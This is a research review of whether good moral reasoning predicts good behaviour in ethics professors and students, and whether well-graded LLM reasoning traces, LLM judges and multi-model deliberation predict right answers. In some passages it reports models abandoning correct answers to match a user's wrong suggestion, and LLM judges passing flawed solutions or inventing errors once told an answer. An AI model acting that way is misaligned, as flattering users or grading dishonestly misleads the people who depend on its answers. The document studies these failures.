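In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) summarise their studies comparing ethics professors, who reason about morality for a living, with other philosophers and, in some cases, with professors in other fields. They looked up voting records, sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, and counted the cups left in American Philosophical Association (APA) meeting rooms. For behaviour they could not observe, they relied on the professors' own reports.

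| Behaviour | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measured directly* | | | |
| Votes per year in state records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replied to a test email | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| On the APA membership list | 62% | 62% | – |
| Paid the conference fee | 74% | 76% | – |
| Left a cup behind after a session | 17% | 18% | – |
| *Reported by the professors* | | | |
| Ate meat from a mammal at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
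| No contact with their mother for over 30 days | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Gave blood in 2008 or 2009 | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Gave at least 3% of income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

The rows on fees and cups compare people at ethics sessions with people at other philosophy sessions. Only the charity row shows a clear difference, and its figures are self-reported. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the professors that each completed survey would earn a $10 donation to charity. The promise raised the response rate of non-ethicist philosophers, who had reported giving the least, from 59% to 67%. The ethicists' rate was 59% with or without the promise.

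In one study, ethicists seemed to behave worse than other philosophers. Of the ethics books that were off the shelves of leading academic libraries, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. But the library records don't show whether ethicists had the books.

Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of their measures by counting how often each group broke the relevant norm. Weighting every measure equally, they found a violation rate of 30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for other philosophers. When they pooled all the observations instead, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.5 percentage points lower for ethicists to 0.8 points higher. A large difference in this kind of everyday conduct is therefore unlikely.

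The survey also shows that people's reports of their own behaviour can be unreliable. In an earlier and fuller account, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) compared answers with records for the same people. The professors reported their voting accurately. But 44% of the ethicists missing from the APA's list said they were members, as did 39% of the other philosophers missing from it. About half of all respondents claimed to answer every student email, but among 122 of these who had received all three test emails, only 31% had answered all three. Some may have ignored the emails because they didn't recognise the name, but the correlation between claimed and actual replies was only 0.14. Philosophers who gave at least two suspicious answers in the survey condemned dishonesty in surveys more strongly than the rest.

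### What the professors' conduct can show

Schwitzgebel and Rust set out several views of what philosophical reflection does. Each leads to a prediction about how ethicists behave and how closely their behaviour matches their stated views.

| View of moral reflection | Ethicists' behaviour | Match with their stated views |
|---|---|---|
| It finds moral truths and people act on them | Better | Closer |
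| It changes neither views nor behaviour | The same | The same |
| It adjusts views to fit what people do anyway | The same | Closer |
| It supplies excuses for bad behaviour | Worse | Closer |
| It finds moral truths but people don't act on them | The same | Perhaps looser |

The ethicists behaved about as well as the other groups. The correlation between stated views and behaviour, averaged over the issues, was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, with no reliable difference between the groups. Ethicists did hold stricter views on some issues, so the results only partly fit the view that reflection changes nothing. For example, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors, but the groups differed much less in what they ate at their last evening meal. On meat,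 at least, the ethicists seem to have reached a conclusion that they often don't act on.

Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that these comparisons rest on two assumptions. The first is that ethicists reflect on practical moral questions more, or more skilfully, than their colleagues do. The second is that the two groups are otherwise alike. If people who struggle to behave well are drawn to ethics, studying it could improve their behaviour and still leave it only average.

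Nobody scored the professors' reasoning, which also limits what the result can show about whether better reasoning predicts better behavior. Professors in other fields are highly educated and would probably do well on Rest's test too. A comparison among good reasoners is weak evidence about the difference between good and poor ones, so the result is compatible with a correlation of 0.20 in the general population. It is stronger evidence against the idea that years of professional practice in moral argument will make someone noticeably better behaved.

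Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical* describes a replication by Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner at German-speaking universities. They surveyed 417 professors and again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. The exception was meat: ethicists held stricter views about eating it and reported eating less. Because the replication relied on self-reports, it can't show whether they actually ate less.

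### Teaching people to reason about morality

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment that did look at restaurant bills, with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses in California. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat, and the rest covered the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article that argued for a demanding conclusion and discussed the arguments for 50 minutes, and could also watch a related video. Cokelet and Singer expected the students in the meat groups to buy less meat, but Schwitzgebel, who had studied ethics professors, expected no detectable change.

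The data included 13,642 campus receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Afterwards, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups.

This is good evidence that a class in moral philosophy can change what people do, but it doesn't show that better reasoning caused the change. All the teachers of the meat groups were vegetarians, some told their students so, and the optional video included footage of factory farms. Nobody graded how well the students argued, so a student who was moved by the footage but reasoned badly about it would still have counted as a success.

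Studies of young offenders come closer to testing whether a higher score leads to better conduct. Heynen and colleagues analysed programmes that try to improve moral judgment, often through group discussions of dilemmas. The programmes raised moral judgment scores by 0.39 standard deviations on average, but their effect on officially recorded reoffending was only 0.03 and not statistically significant.

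There are too few data to conclude that better moral reasoning doesn't prevent crime. Each average comes from eleven studies, but only two studies measured both outcomes, so the offenders whose scores rose were mostly not the ones whose records were checked. The three studies that assigned offenders at random found almost no gain in moral judgment (0.03), compared with 0.49 in the eight that did not, although with so few studies this difference could be due to chance. If the programmes barely improved reasoning, there is no reason to expect them to reduce crime.

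The expected effect is also tiny. Even if the whole correlation of 0.20 between reasoning and behaviour were causal, a gain of 0.39 standard deviations in reasoning would improve behaviour by only about 0.08 standard deviations (0.39 × 0.20). A trial would need nearly 5,000 people to detect an effect of that size reliably, but the studies of reoffending had 181 on average.

### Between judging and acting

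Part of the gap between moral reasoning and behavior arises after people have judged what is right. In an experiment Sharie McNamee published in 1977, students had the chance to help a stranger who seemed to be suffering after taking a drug. While 72% of them said helping was right, 57% did not help, so at least 29% failed to do what they thought was right. Students at higher stages of moral reasoning helped more often, but you couldn't tell from their scores which of those who approved of helping would do it.

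One explanation is that judgment is only one of several steps toward acting well. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a view in which a person must also notice that a situation is a moral one, choose the moral option over others, and persist until it is done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people notice the problem 80% of the time, put morality first 60% of the time, and follow through 70% of the time. Someone who judges correctly in 60% of cases will then act well in about 20% of them, and someone who judges correctly in 90% will act well in about 30%. The 30-point gap in judgment shrinks to a gap of about 10 points in conduct, even though acting well requires correct judgment in every case.

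*Bridging the Divide*, a study of academic dishonesty, found the same pattern. Students who believed a form of cheating was morally wrong were less likely to do it, but the link was indirect. It depended on whether they felt a responsibility not to cheat and whether they talked themselves out of their own standards.

Moral identity and moral emotions predict behaviour no better than moral reasoning does, though they should if motivation is the missing part. Moral identity is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are, and many psychologists expected it to predict behaviour better than reasoning. Hertz and Krettenauer combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, about the same as for moral reasoning. Studies that relied entirely on self-reports gave larger correlations, so the true figure may be lower.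 Malti and Krettenauer (2013) combined 42 studies of the emotions that children and adolescents associate with good and bad acts, such as guilt after a theft, and found a link with behaviour equivalent to a correlation of about 0.18.

Measures of moral reasoning, identity and emotion may each capture a different part of what leads people to act, so they may predict behavior better together than separately. In *Phronesis and the Knowledge–Action Gap in Moral Psychology and Moral Education*, Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues review identity and emotion as explanations of the gap between moral knowledge and action, and suggest a synthesis based on phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. But the average correlations give no reason to prefer identity or emotion to reasoning as a single predictor.

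Behaviour also depends on the situation. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push one person into its path. According to *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review, most people judge pushing wrong when they read about the dilemma, but most act to save the larger number when they face the same choice in a simulation. Even a sincere written answer may therefore be a poor guide to what someone would do. It can also be hard to say which behaviour is better, since philosophers disagree about whether to push.

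Another possible explanation is that people often decide first and look for reasons afterwards. If so, good reasoners would behave the same as other people but have better excuses. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, argue that the ordinary behaviour of ethics professors challenges the idea that explicit reasoning strongly influences conduct.

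Moral arguments can also make behaviour worse when they serve as excuses. In an experiment in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, participants wrote moral arguments for a side the researchers had assigned, then had a chance to keep money unethically. Those whose arguments rationalised misconduct behaved worse. None of the scores for moral reasoning were designed to detect this effect, and a fluent rationalisation that appeals to rights and principles could even be scored at a high stage.

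### One act or many

Defenders of the link can reply that single acts are a poor test. Whether Ana returns a lost wallet today depends on whether she is late for work and whether anyone is watching, as well as on her character. These accidents average out over many acts, just as luck averages out over a season of forecasts. If a reasoning score correlates at r with each single act, and the acts correlate at c with one another, its correlation with the total of k acts is

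r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

If moral reasoning has a correlation of 0.20 with a single act (r), and acts have a correlation of 0.20 with each other (c), then reasoning has a correlation of 0.38 with overall behavior across ten acts. The better reasoner of two people would then behave better overall about 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a single act.

The argument is sound, but it helps only with predicting a person's general conduct. An employer worried about one large theft still has the weaker prediction. The gain also depends on r staying the same for every act in the total. Some of the behaviour in the 151 studies, such as a record of delinquency, already sums up many acts.

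In their survey, Schwitzgebel and Rust gave each professor a point for each of seven kinds of good conduct, including voting, answering emails and keeping in touch with their mother. Ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5. The scores were equally spread out in all three groups, so the ethicists' average doesn't come from a mixture of unusually good and unusually bad people. But seven acts are few, and keeping in touch with one's mother may have little to do with carrying a donor card. If so, adding the acts together removes little of the noise.

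## Does well-scored model reasoning lead to right answers?

AI models are in some ways easier to study than people. Researchers can give a model thousands of questions with known answers. They can also ask it the same question many times and compare the reasoning traces that ended in a right answer with those that ended in a wrong one. Because the model is the same each time, this separates the quality of the reasoning from the ability of the reasoner more cleanly than most studies of people can.

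### Ways to grade a trace

The most direct method is to check each step. A program can do this for arithmetic, as it does for each solution in *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems. For other kinds of step, researchers usually use an LLM judge. The instructions for the judge in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) list guessing, skipped steps, logical errors, arithmetic errors and misused formulas as flaws, even when the final answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used a narrower definition for physics, counting a step as an error only if it made a false claim, so a missing proof did not count.

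Graders can also compare a trace with a standard solution. The guidelines for human graders in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, award 7 × M/N points to a trace that covers M of the N standard steps. They add 3 points for a right answer and subtract 1 − (k − 1)/N for a first error at step k, so earlier errors lose more points. A trace that covers four of five steps, has its first error at step 2 and ends in the right answer gets 5.6 + 3 − 0.8 = 7.8 points, before any penalties for repetition or lack of rigour. Because the total includes points for the answer, only the points for the steps can fairly be used to predict correctness.

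A simpler approach is to count behaviours that look like careful thinking, such as checking a result or going back to try another method. This doesn't require judging whether any step is valid.

### RAudit

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) used a rubric that resembles the standards for human deliberation. An LLM judge scores a reasoning trace from 0 to 1 on four criteria without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model reads that towns with car-free school streets have fewer accidents, and concludes that closing Mill Street would prevent accidents. The scores below are invented.

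| Criterion | What the judge looks for | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical validity | The conclusion follows from the steps | 0.6 |
| Evidential support | Evidence backs every claim | 0.9 |
| Consideration of alternatives | The model explored and answered competing explanations | 0.2 |
| Causal alignment | The evidence is of a kind that can support a causal claim | 0.3 |

The trace leaves out the possibility that those towns had less traffic to begin with. If the four criteria have equal weight, it scores 0.5. Chang and Geng set a target of 0.8 and return any trace below it to the model with a critique, for up to five rounds.

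They first tested the method on 500 school mathematics problems in which a user confidently suggested a wrong answer. These suggestions lowered the models' accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points. In one case, Llama 3.3 added 20 and 25, got 45, and then answered 50 to match the user. The judge pointed out the contradiction, and the model changed its answer to 45. A judge can spot this kind of contradiction without knowing the right answer.

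The second test used causal questions with a trap, such as a hidden common cause. The table shows the results for five older models under the strictest version of each test's audit.

| Model | Change in accuracy, mathematics | Change in accuracy, causal questions | Detected causal errors left uncorrected | Right causal answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +5.8 | +0.9 | 51% | 32% |
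| Llama 3.3 70B | +6.4 | +9.7 | 50% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.2 | +0.9 | 51% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | +3.2 | −2.2 | 48% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.6 | +8.0 | 55% | 21% |

The audit helped every model in mathematics, but on causal questions it clearly helped only Llama and Claude. The models failed to correct about half of the errors the judge found, and they abandoned many correct answers.

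These gains show how criticism affects an answer, but not whether higher-scored traces are more often right. Chang and Geng compared the audited answers with a single unaudited attempt, so some of the improvement may come from having another try. In the strictest causal audit, the judge also named the trap, which gave the model a hint about the content. Because the four scores are combined into one number, the results can't show whether considering alternatives mattered more than citing evidence.

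In 51 causal cases, no form of the audit led any model to the right answer. The models wrote orderly, explicit arguments but filled them with the same mistaken assumptions. A judge who checks only whether the steps support the conclusion will approve such an argument, just as the Deliberative Reason Index gives a high score to a group whose views are coherent but wrong.

### Errors and answers in physics

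Yeadon and colleagues measured more directly how often sound steps and right answers occur together. They collected 237 solutions by three leading models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists annotated about three quarters of the solutions, and two LLMs debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed which label.

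| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No error in the steps | 130 | 0 |
| At least one error | 24 | 83 |

Every solution without an error reached the right answer, compared with 22% of those with an error. This is a correlation of 0.81, far above the 0.19 for single forecasts. Part of the correlation is true by definition, because a wrong final answer is itself an error. The annotators also had the reference answers, so they may have overlooked small errors in solutions that reached the right answer.

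The link is weaker when LLM judges do the grading. Yeadon and colleagues tested how well eight models could find errors in reasoning traces without seeing the reference answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty traces a judge flags and the share of clean traces it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' mean score was 0.637, and they identified the exact step of the first error in only 26% of the faulty traces.

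Models given the same instructions varied widely around the average. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged about 83% of the solutions with wrong answers and only 4% of the clean ones, so its verdicts were a good guide to correctness. DeepSeek's V4 Flash caught almost every error, but its verdicts were nearly useless because it flagged 94.5% of all solutions.

### Sixteen attempts at one question

A judge's verdict might also predict right answers only because favorable verdicts and right answers are both more common on easy questions. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) controlled for this. They had ten models answer 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 hard science questions sixteen times each. They measured three features of every reasoning trace and subtracted the model's average for that question from each, leaving only the differences between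 its attempts.

The features were length, the share of the text spent on review (checking, restating or going back over earlier work), and the failed-step fraction, which is the share of steps that belong to abandoned attempts. To calculate this fraction, an LLM turned each trace into a diagram of steps and marked the attempts that the model had abandoned. A false step still counts as successful if the model didn't abandon it.

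Among answers to the same question, the right ones generally had shorter traces, less review and a lower failed-step fraction. Only the link with failed-step fraction held for all ten models in both subjects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics answers, for example, were more often right when it reviewed more. Length was also a poor predictor in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025), where a classifier using only trace length predicted correctness with low accuracy.

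Most of these models explored more alternatives when an attempt was going badly, so scoring deliberation by the number of alternatives explored would tend to rate worse attempts higher. Like the doubt in the financial analysts' less accurate notes, this sign of careful thinking partly reflects how much trouble the writer is having. Trying several methods could still help a model on a question it would otherwise get wrong.

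Feng and colleagues tested whether the failed-step fraction can help pick correct answers. For each of 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, they sampled 64 answers and picked the one with the lowest fraction. This improved accuracy by about 5 to 13 percentage points over picking at random. The LLM that drew the diagrams did not know the right answers and was among the weakest at mathematics.

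They also took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off after a failed attempt, and had the model continue. In other versions, they first deleted the failed attempt or replaced it with a short summary. The table shows how often the new answers were right.

| Model and failed attempt | Attempt kept | Replaced by a summary | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
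| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Deleting the failed attempt helped in every row, which is good evidence that a bad start can mislead a model even after it has switched to another approach. But all these traces had gone wrong, so deleting any stretch of them might have helped by giving the model a fresher start. Comparing this with deleting a successful stretch of the same length would settle the question.

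### Right answers from wrong steps

Some reasoning errors don't affect the answer. In an example from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a model miscalculated 25,913 as 26,047. The next step took the smaller of −69 and a large positive number that depended on that figure, so the result was −69 either way.

Estimates of how often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning vary widely. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) found flawed reasoning behind more than half of the right answers from three small models. Three LLM judges scored each reasoning step 0, 0.5 or 1, and Advani called a trace flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

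| Study | What counted as a flaw | Share of right answers with a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| *EngTrace*, five leading models | An arithmetic slip in the displayed work | 0.6–14.3% |
| *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* | A process score of 3 or less | 6.6% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false claim | 15.6% |
| Advani, three small models | An average step score below 0.8 | 50–69% |

Some of this range is due to the models, since Advani's had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and the physics solutions came from the best models of spring 2026. The definitions matter too. Under Advani's threshold, a four-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, but a six-step trace with one wrong step averages 0.83 and passes. Advani's figures also cover only right answers. If 95% of wrong answers had flawed steps, the score would still be a useful predictor.

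A flaw may also be irrelevant to the argument. Among the 24 physics solutions with a right answer and an error, eight had the error in a side attempt or repaired it later, seven had it in a supplementary remark, and seven had a calculation slip that didn't affect the result. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one of these, the question was how a mute changes the frequency of a violin's sound. The model's answer that a certain value goes down was correct, but its argument was about the amplitude. If only answers without a valid argument count as lucky, about 1% of right answers were lucky.

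Flagging these harmless errors is a false alarm for someone who wants only the answer, but the errors matter more to someone who will reuse the method on a new problem, where the same mistake may lead to a wrong answer.

Advani also told the small models to critique their own reasoning or verify each step. Both instructions usually made the reasoning slightly worse, while giving the models relevant source material improved it. Larger models may respond better to the instructions. Adding outward signs of care also did not help forecasters who knew that graders would read their rationales.

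### Traces from the wrong maze

The strongest evidence that a trace's quality can differ from the correctness of its answer comes from models trained on nonsensical traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025; also known by co-author Kaya Stechly's name) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a log of a standard search algorithm's exploration of it, and a correct path. The model learned to write a log and then a path. Since the log follows fixed rules, a program could replay it and reject it at the first illegal move.

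Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the logs, so that each maze came with its own correct path but the log for a different maze. The table shows how often models found a path through new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

| Logs in the training data | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| From the right maze | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| From a different maze | 83.3% | 89.1% |

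Models trained on irrelevant logs did as well as or better than the others, although they never wrote a valid log. Irrelevant logs still helped far more than no logs. As the researchers shuffled a larger share of the logs, accuracy fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%. The researchers suggest that the logs' consistency matters more than their meaning.

This result shows that a model can get right answers without writing valid steps. Every trace from the best model in the table would score zero on content. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which learn from text that is mostly about the problem at hand. The tested models had about 380 million parameters and wrote only formal logs, though the researchers found broadly similar results when they retrained an existing model with 8 billion parameters.

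For models trained on the right logs, validity still predicted correctness. The checker accepts a log only if the path matches it, so a valid log should always come with a right path. In the cave-like mazes, 81.1% of the right paths had valid logs, so paths with invalid logs were right only about 20% of the time.

Further training weakened this link. Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the paths. Accuracy in cave-like mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of right paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. These figures imply that the model was now right about 82% of the time when its log was invalid. An invalid log had therefore become a poor sign of a wrong path, though a valid log still reliably indicated a right one. The same training did not reduce validity in the models for mazes without loops, so the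 decline isn't inevitable. Anyone who has tested a trace score on one version of a model should test it again after more training. These results don't show whether a valid trace also reports how the model reached its answer.

### Doctors and GPT-4

In an early example from medicine, a model scored higher on reasoning than its answers justified. In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (2024), Stephanie Cabral and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 21 attendings (senior hospital physicians) and 18 residents (doctors still in training). Each doctor worked through one of 20 simulated cases in four stages, and GPT-4 did all 20 (Mitchell, 2024, *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*).

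Graders used the R-IDEA scale, which gives up to 10 points for a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading one and a discussion of alternatives. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reports these results:

| | GPT-4 | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Estimated chance of a score of 8 or more | 99% | 76% | 56% |
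| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

The residents had the lowest scores and made the fewest errors. GPT-4 had the highest scores, but its diagnoses were only about as accurate as the doctors'. The scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, and a writer who explains more has more chances to say something false. But the error counts are small. If each stage of a case counts as one response, GPT-4 made errors in about 11 responses and the residents in about 2.

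In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview got a perfect R-IDEA score in 78 of 80 cases, compared with 47 for GPT-4, 28 for attending physicians and 16 for residents. The model was not significantly better than any of them at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. When nearly every response gets full marks, readers can't use the score to pick out the bad ones.

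The final version of this study, published in Science in April 2026, also tested diagnoses of real patients. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of 76 emergency patients at first assessment, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians. The model, which had scored higher on reasoning, was therefore also more accurate in its diagnoses. An expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* pointed out that the task was to write a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time.

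Using a high-scoring model did little to raise physicians' own scores in a trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, while physicians scored 74% without it and 76% with it.

As with the forecasters, these comparisons are evidence about which reasoner is better, not about which of its answers to trust.

### What LLM judges respond to

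A text's style can raise the score it gets from an LLM judge, as it can with a human reader. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, used three leading models to grade texts that 32 other models had written for 100 tasks. They argue that the judges rely heavily on length, formatting, fluency and a confident tone. One task was a pitch to investors for a tutoring company in China. The judges praised its professional presentation and gave it more than 9 out of 10, but none mentioned that China had banned for-profit school tutoring in 2021.

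The judges ranked the models' writing almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but the correlation on individual texts was 0.72. Averaging over many texts removes noise, as it does when forecasters are scored over a season. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank models but much less reliable for deciding whether to trust one answer. Agreement was also lower for the better writers, where a careful reader would most want help telling good from very good.

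Some of the agreement came from the grading form. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation was only about 0.24. Giving the judges the same five headings, such as "content" and "style", restored 62% of the total agreement, even though they still wrote their own criteria.

Song and colleagues next told the judges to recall relevant knowledge and think about their own biases before writing a rubric. Overall agreement fell, which they take as evidence that the earlier consensus was shallow. But the new procedure also gave each judge a different rubric, which alone would lower agreement. Their better evidence is that agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards exist, and fell in literature. The study graded finished writing, so the size of the effect may differ for reasoning traces.

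Being told the answer can distort how a judge evaluates the steps. Yeadon and colleagues took the physics solutions that ended in a wrong answer and told seven judges that this answer was correct. The judges flagged errors 39 percentage points less often than when they were given no answer. One judge, Fable 5, went from flagging 83% of these solutions to 19%. When a judge had previously found the exact error, it now passed the solution 55% of the time.

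The reverse also happened. When the researchers gave the judges a wrong answer as the correct one, the judges flagged sound solutions 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the new complaints, the judge claimed to find a nonexistent mistake in an intermediate step. The experiment demonstrates what critics could only suspect about the crisis studies, that a grader who thinks the result was bad will find fault with the process. This bias is also a practical problem, because 16 of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely had a defective reference answer.

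### Steps that someone can check

The reliability of a trace score depends largely on whether each step can be checked against something other than how plausible it sounds. In a maze, a move into a wall is illegal however well the model explains it. In arithmetic, anyone can redo the sum. Both tasks are close to what Laughlin called intellective tasks, which have a provable answer.

Many tasks have both kinds of step. *EngTrace* can detect a wrong sum automatically, but a solution that misstates an engineering rule and still computes the right answer passes all its automatic checks, so a reader who knows the rule has to catch the mistake. Readers can also disagree about errors in physics solutions. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on where the first one was.

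Graders of clinical reasoning have to judge whether an explanation is convincing, and they may disagree. In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, ChatGPT-4 gave students a median score of 5 out of 6 for clinical reasoning, while physicians gave a median of 4. Their agreement was 0.033 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Using more judges doesn't solve this problem. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had 26 models grade essays from the Thai bar exam. On the essays that divided the qualified human examiners, 22 of the models leaned towards the same side, so a panel of models would have reported near-consensus.

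Judges can also agree about a text's features but disagree about its quality. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 LLM judges split 8 to 11 over which of two answers about home workouts was better, although their descriptions matched. Across many such pairs, judges who preferred different answers still agreed on 85.9% of the features. A rubric can make graders consistent about whether a trace considers alternatives, but it can't settle how much that should count.

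Diagnoses and forecasts have steps that are hard to check but answers that eventually become known. Researchers can therefore use the outcomes to weight each feature, as Karvetski and colleagues did with their sixty patterns. They cannot do this for a business plan that nobody carries out or a moral argument with no agreed answer, where a high score may mean only that the judge found the text persuasive.

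## Do groups of models that deliberate well decide well?

Several models can also discuss a question before they answer it, as a jury or a committee does. Developers use such groups to catch errors, and some researchers have proposed using them as simulated citizens' assemblies or as stand-ins for people missing from a real assembly. Researchers can score the transcripts of these discussions with the measures designed for people.

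### Simulated assemblies

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) provides the fullest comparison with people. In each run, five agents, each a separate instance of a language model, considered a topic from one of twelve real citizens' assemblies, such as whether to replace an old timber bridge in Fremantle, Australia. They filled in the survey for the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures how well a group's choices fit its considerations, before and after two rounds of discussion. Some groups received only an instruction to deliberate, while others received detailed instructions to give reasons, respect one another, engage with opposing arguments and avoid premature consensus. The control groups, one third of the total, filled in the survey twice without any discussion.

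Flechtner tested eleven line-ups of models. Nine each consisted of copies of a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, and two mixed models from different companies. Every combination was run five times, for a total of 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs. The table's DRI and diversity figures for models come from the runs with detailed instructions.

| | Model groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality (AQuA), average | 2.94 | 2.98 |
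| Discussion quality, standard deviation | 0.12–0.13 | 0.43 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity | +0.3 | −1.2 |

The models' discussions scored almost as high as the EuroPolis speeches on AQuA, the automated measure trained on Facebook comments. The small difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.052).

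The scores varied far less among the models than among people, but averaging may explain much of this. The models' figures cover 1,320 whole discussions, while the 910 human scores appear to be for single speeches. If ten speeches vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.43, their average has a standard deviation of 0.43/√10, or about 0.14, which is close to the models' figure. Whatever the cause, scores this uniform are of little use for prediction.

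Comparing averages also can't show whether groups with better discussions get better results. A direct test would correlate each discussion's AQuA score with the same group's gain in DRI.

### What survives correction

With detailed instructions, discussion raised the models' DRI by 0.029 compared with answering the survey twice. With the bare instruction, the gain was smaller and could be due to chance. People in the twelve assemblies gained 0.099, but that is a before-and-after change that wasn't compared with groups that had no discussion.

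The evidence that models gained is stronger for the dozen topics tested than for topics in general. When Flechtner shuffled the experimental conditions within each topic, an average gain this large rarely appeared (p = 0.015 after correction). Resampling the topics gave a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.076, so a different dozen topics might have shown no gain. The interval for people is also wide, from 0.026 to 0.196. Models probably gained less than people, but the ratio of the two averages, about one third, is only a rough estimate of how much less.

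The effect was largest for the Fremantle bridge, at about 0.24, and negative for Swiss health reform and for policy on begging in Uppsala, Sweden. Flechtner concludes that discussion between models works better on concrete local questions than on contested moral ones. But with twelve topics, some could stand out by chance, and none of the single-topic effects was statistically significant after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the 1,980 runs as a benchmark called DelibSim, also reports that the effects by topic were not significant after correction. The difference between local and moral questions is therefore a hypothesis that another study would need to test.

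### Five copies of one model

Flechtner measured diversity by treating each agent's survey answers as a point in space and averaging the distances between all pairs in a group. The models started about a third as far apart as people did. Copies of one model with the same instructions would be expected to answer alike, especially since they ran at temperature zero, a setting at which a model almost always picks its most likely next word. But even the groups that mixed models from different companies started with an average distance of only 9.5, about half the human level.

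Such similar views may leave deliberation little room to raise the DRI. In Flechtner's formula, the DRI is 1 minus twice the average gap between a pair's agreement on the considerations and its agreement on the options. If the agents' answers correlate at 0.95 on the considerations and 0.90 on the options, the DRI starts at 0.90, and deliberation could raise it by at most 0.10.

Flechtner accepts that models may start with the shared understanding that people have to build, but counts this as a failure too, because much of deliberation's value comes from bringing different perspectives together. That is a fair standard for a simulated assembly, but it doesn't answer the objection that the small gain is weak evidence about the models' ability to reason together, since they can't reconcile views that none of them holds.

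In a pilot experiment, Flechtner gave each of the five agents in a group a different viewpoint, so that they had more to disagree about. Flechtner sorted real participants' survey answers into five clusters per topic and had a model turn each cluster into a written viewpoint. One viewpoint on the bridge, for example, was that steel parts would destroy its character. In 60 discussions of three topics by two models, starting diversity was 27.7, up from 7.5 and well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve.

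| Change after discussion | Models with assigned views | People |
|---|---|---|
| DRI | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Agreement on considerations | +0.07 | +0.08 |
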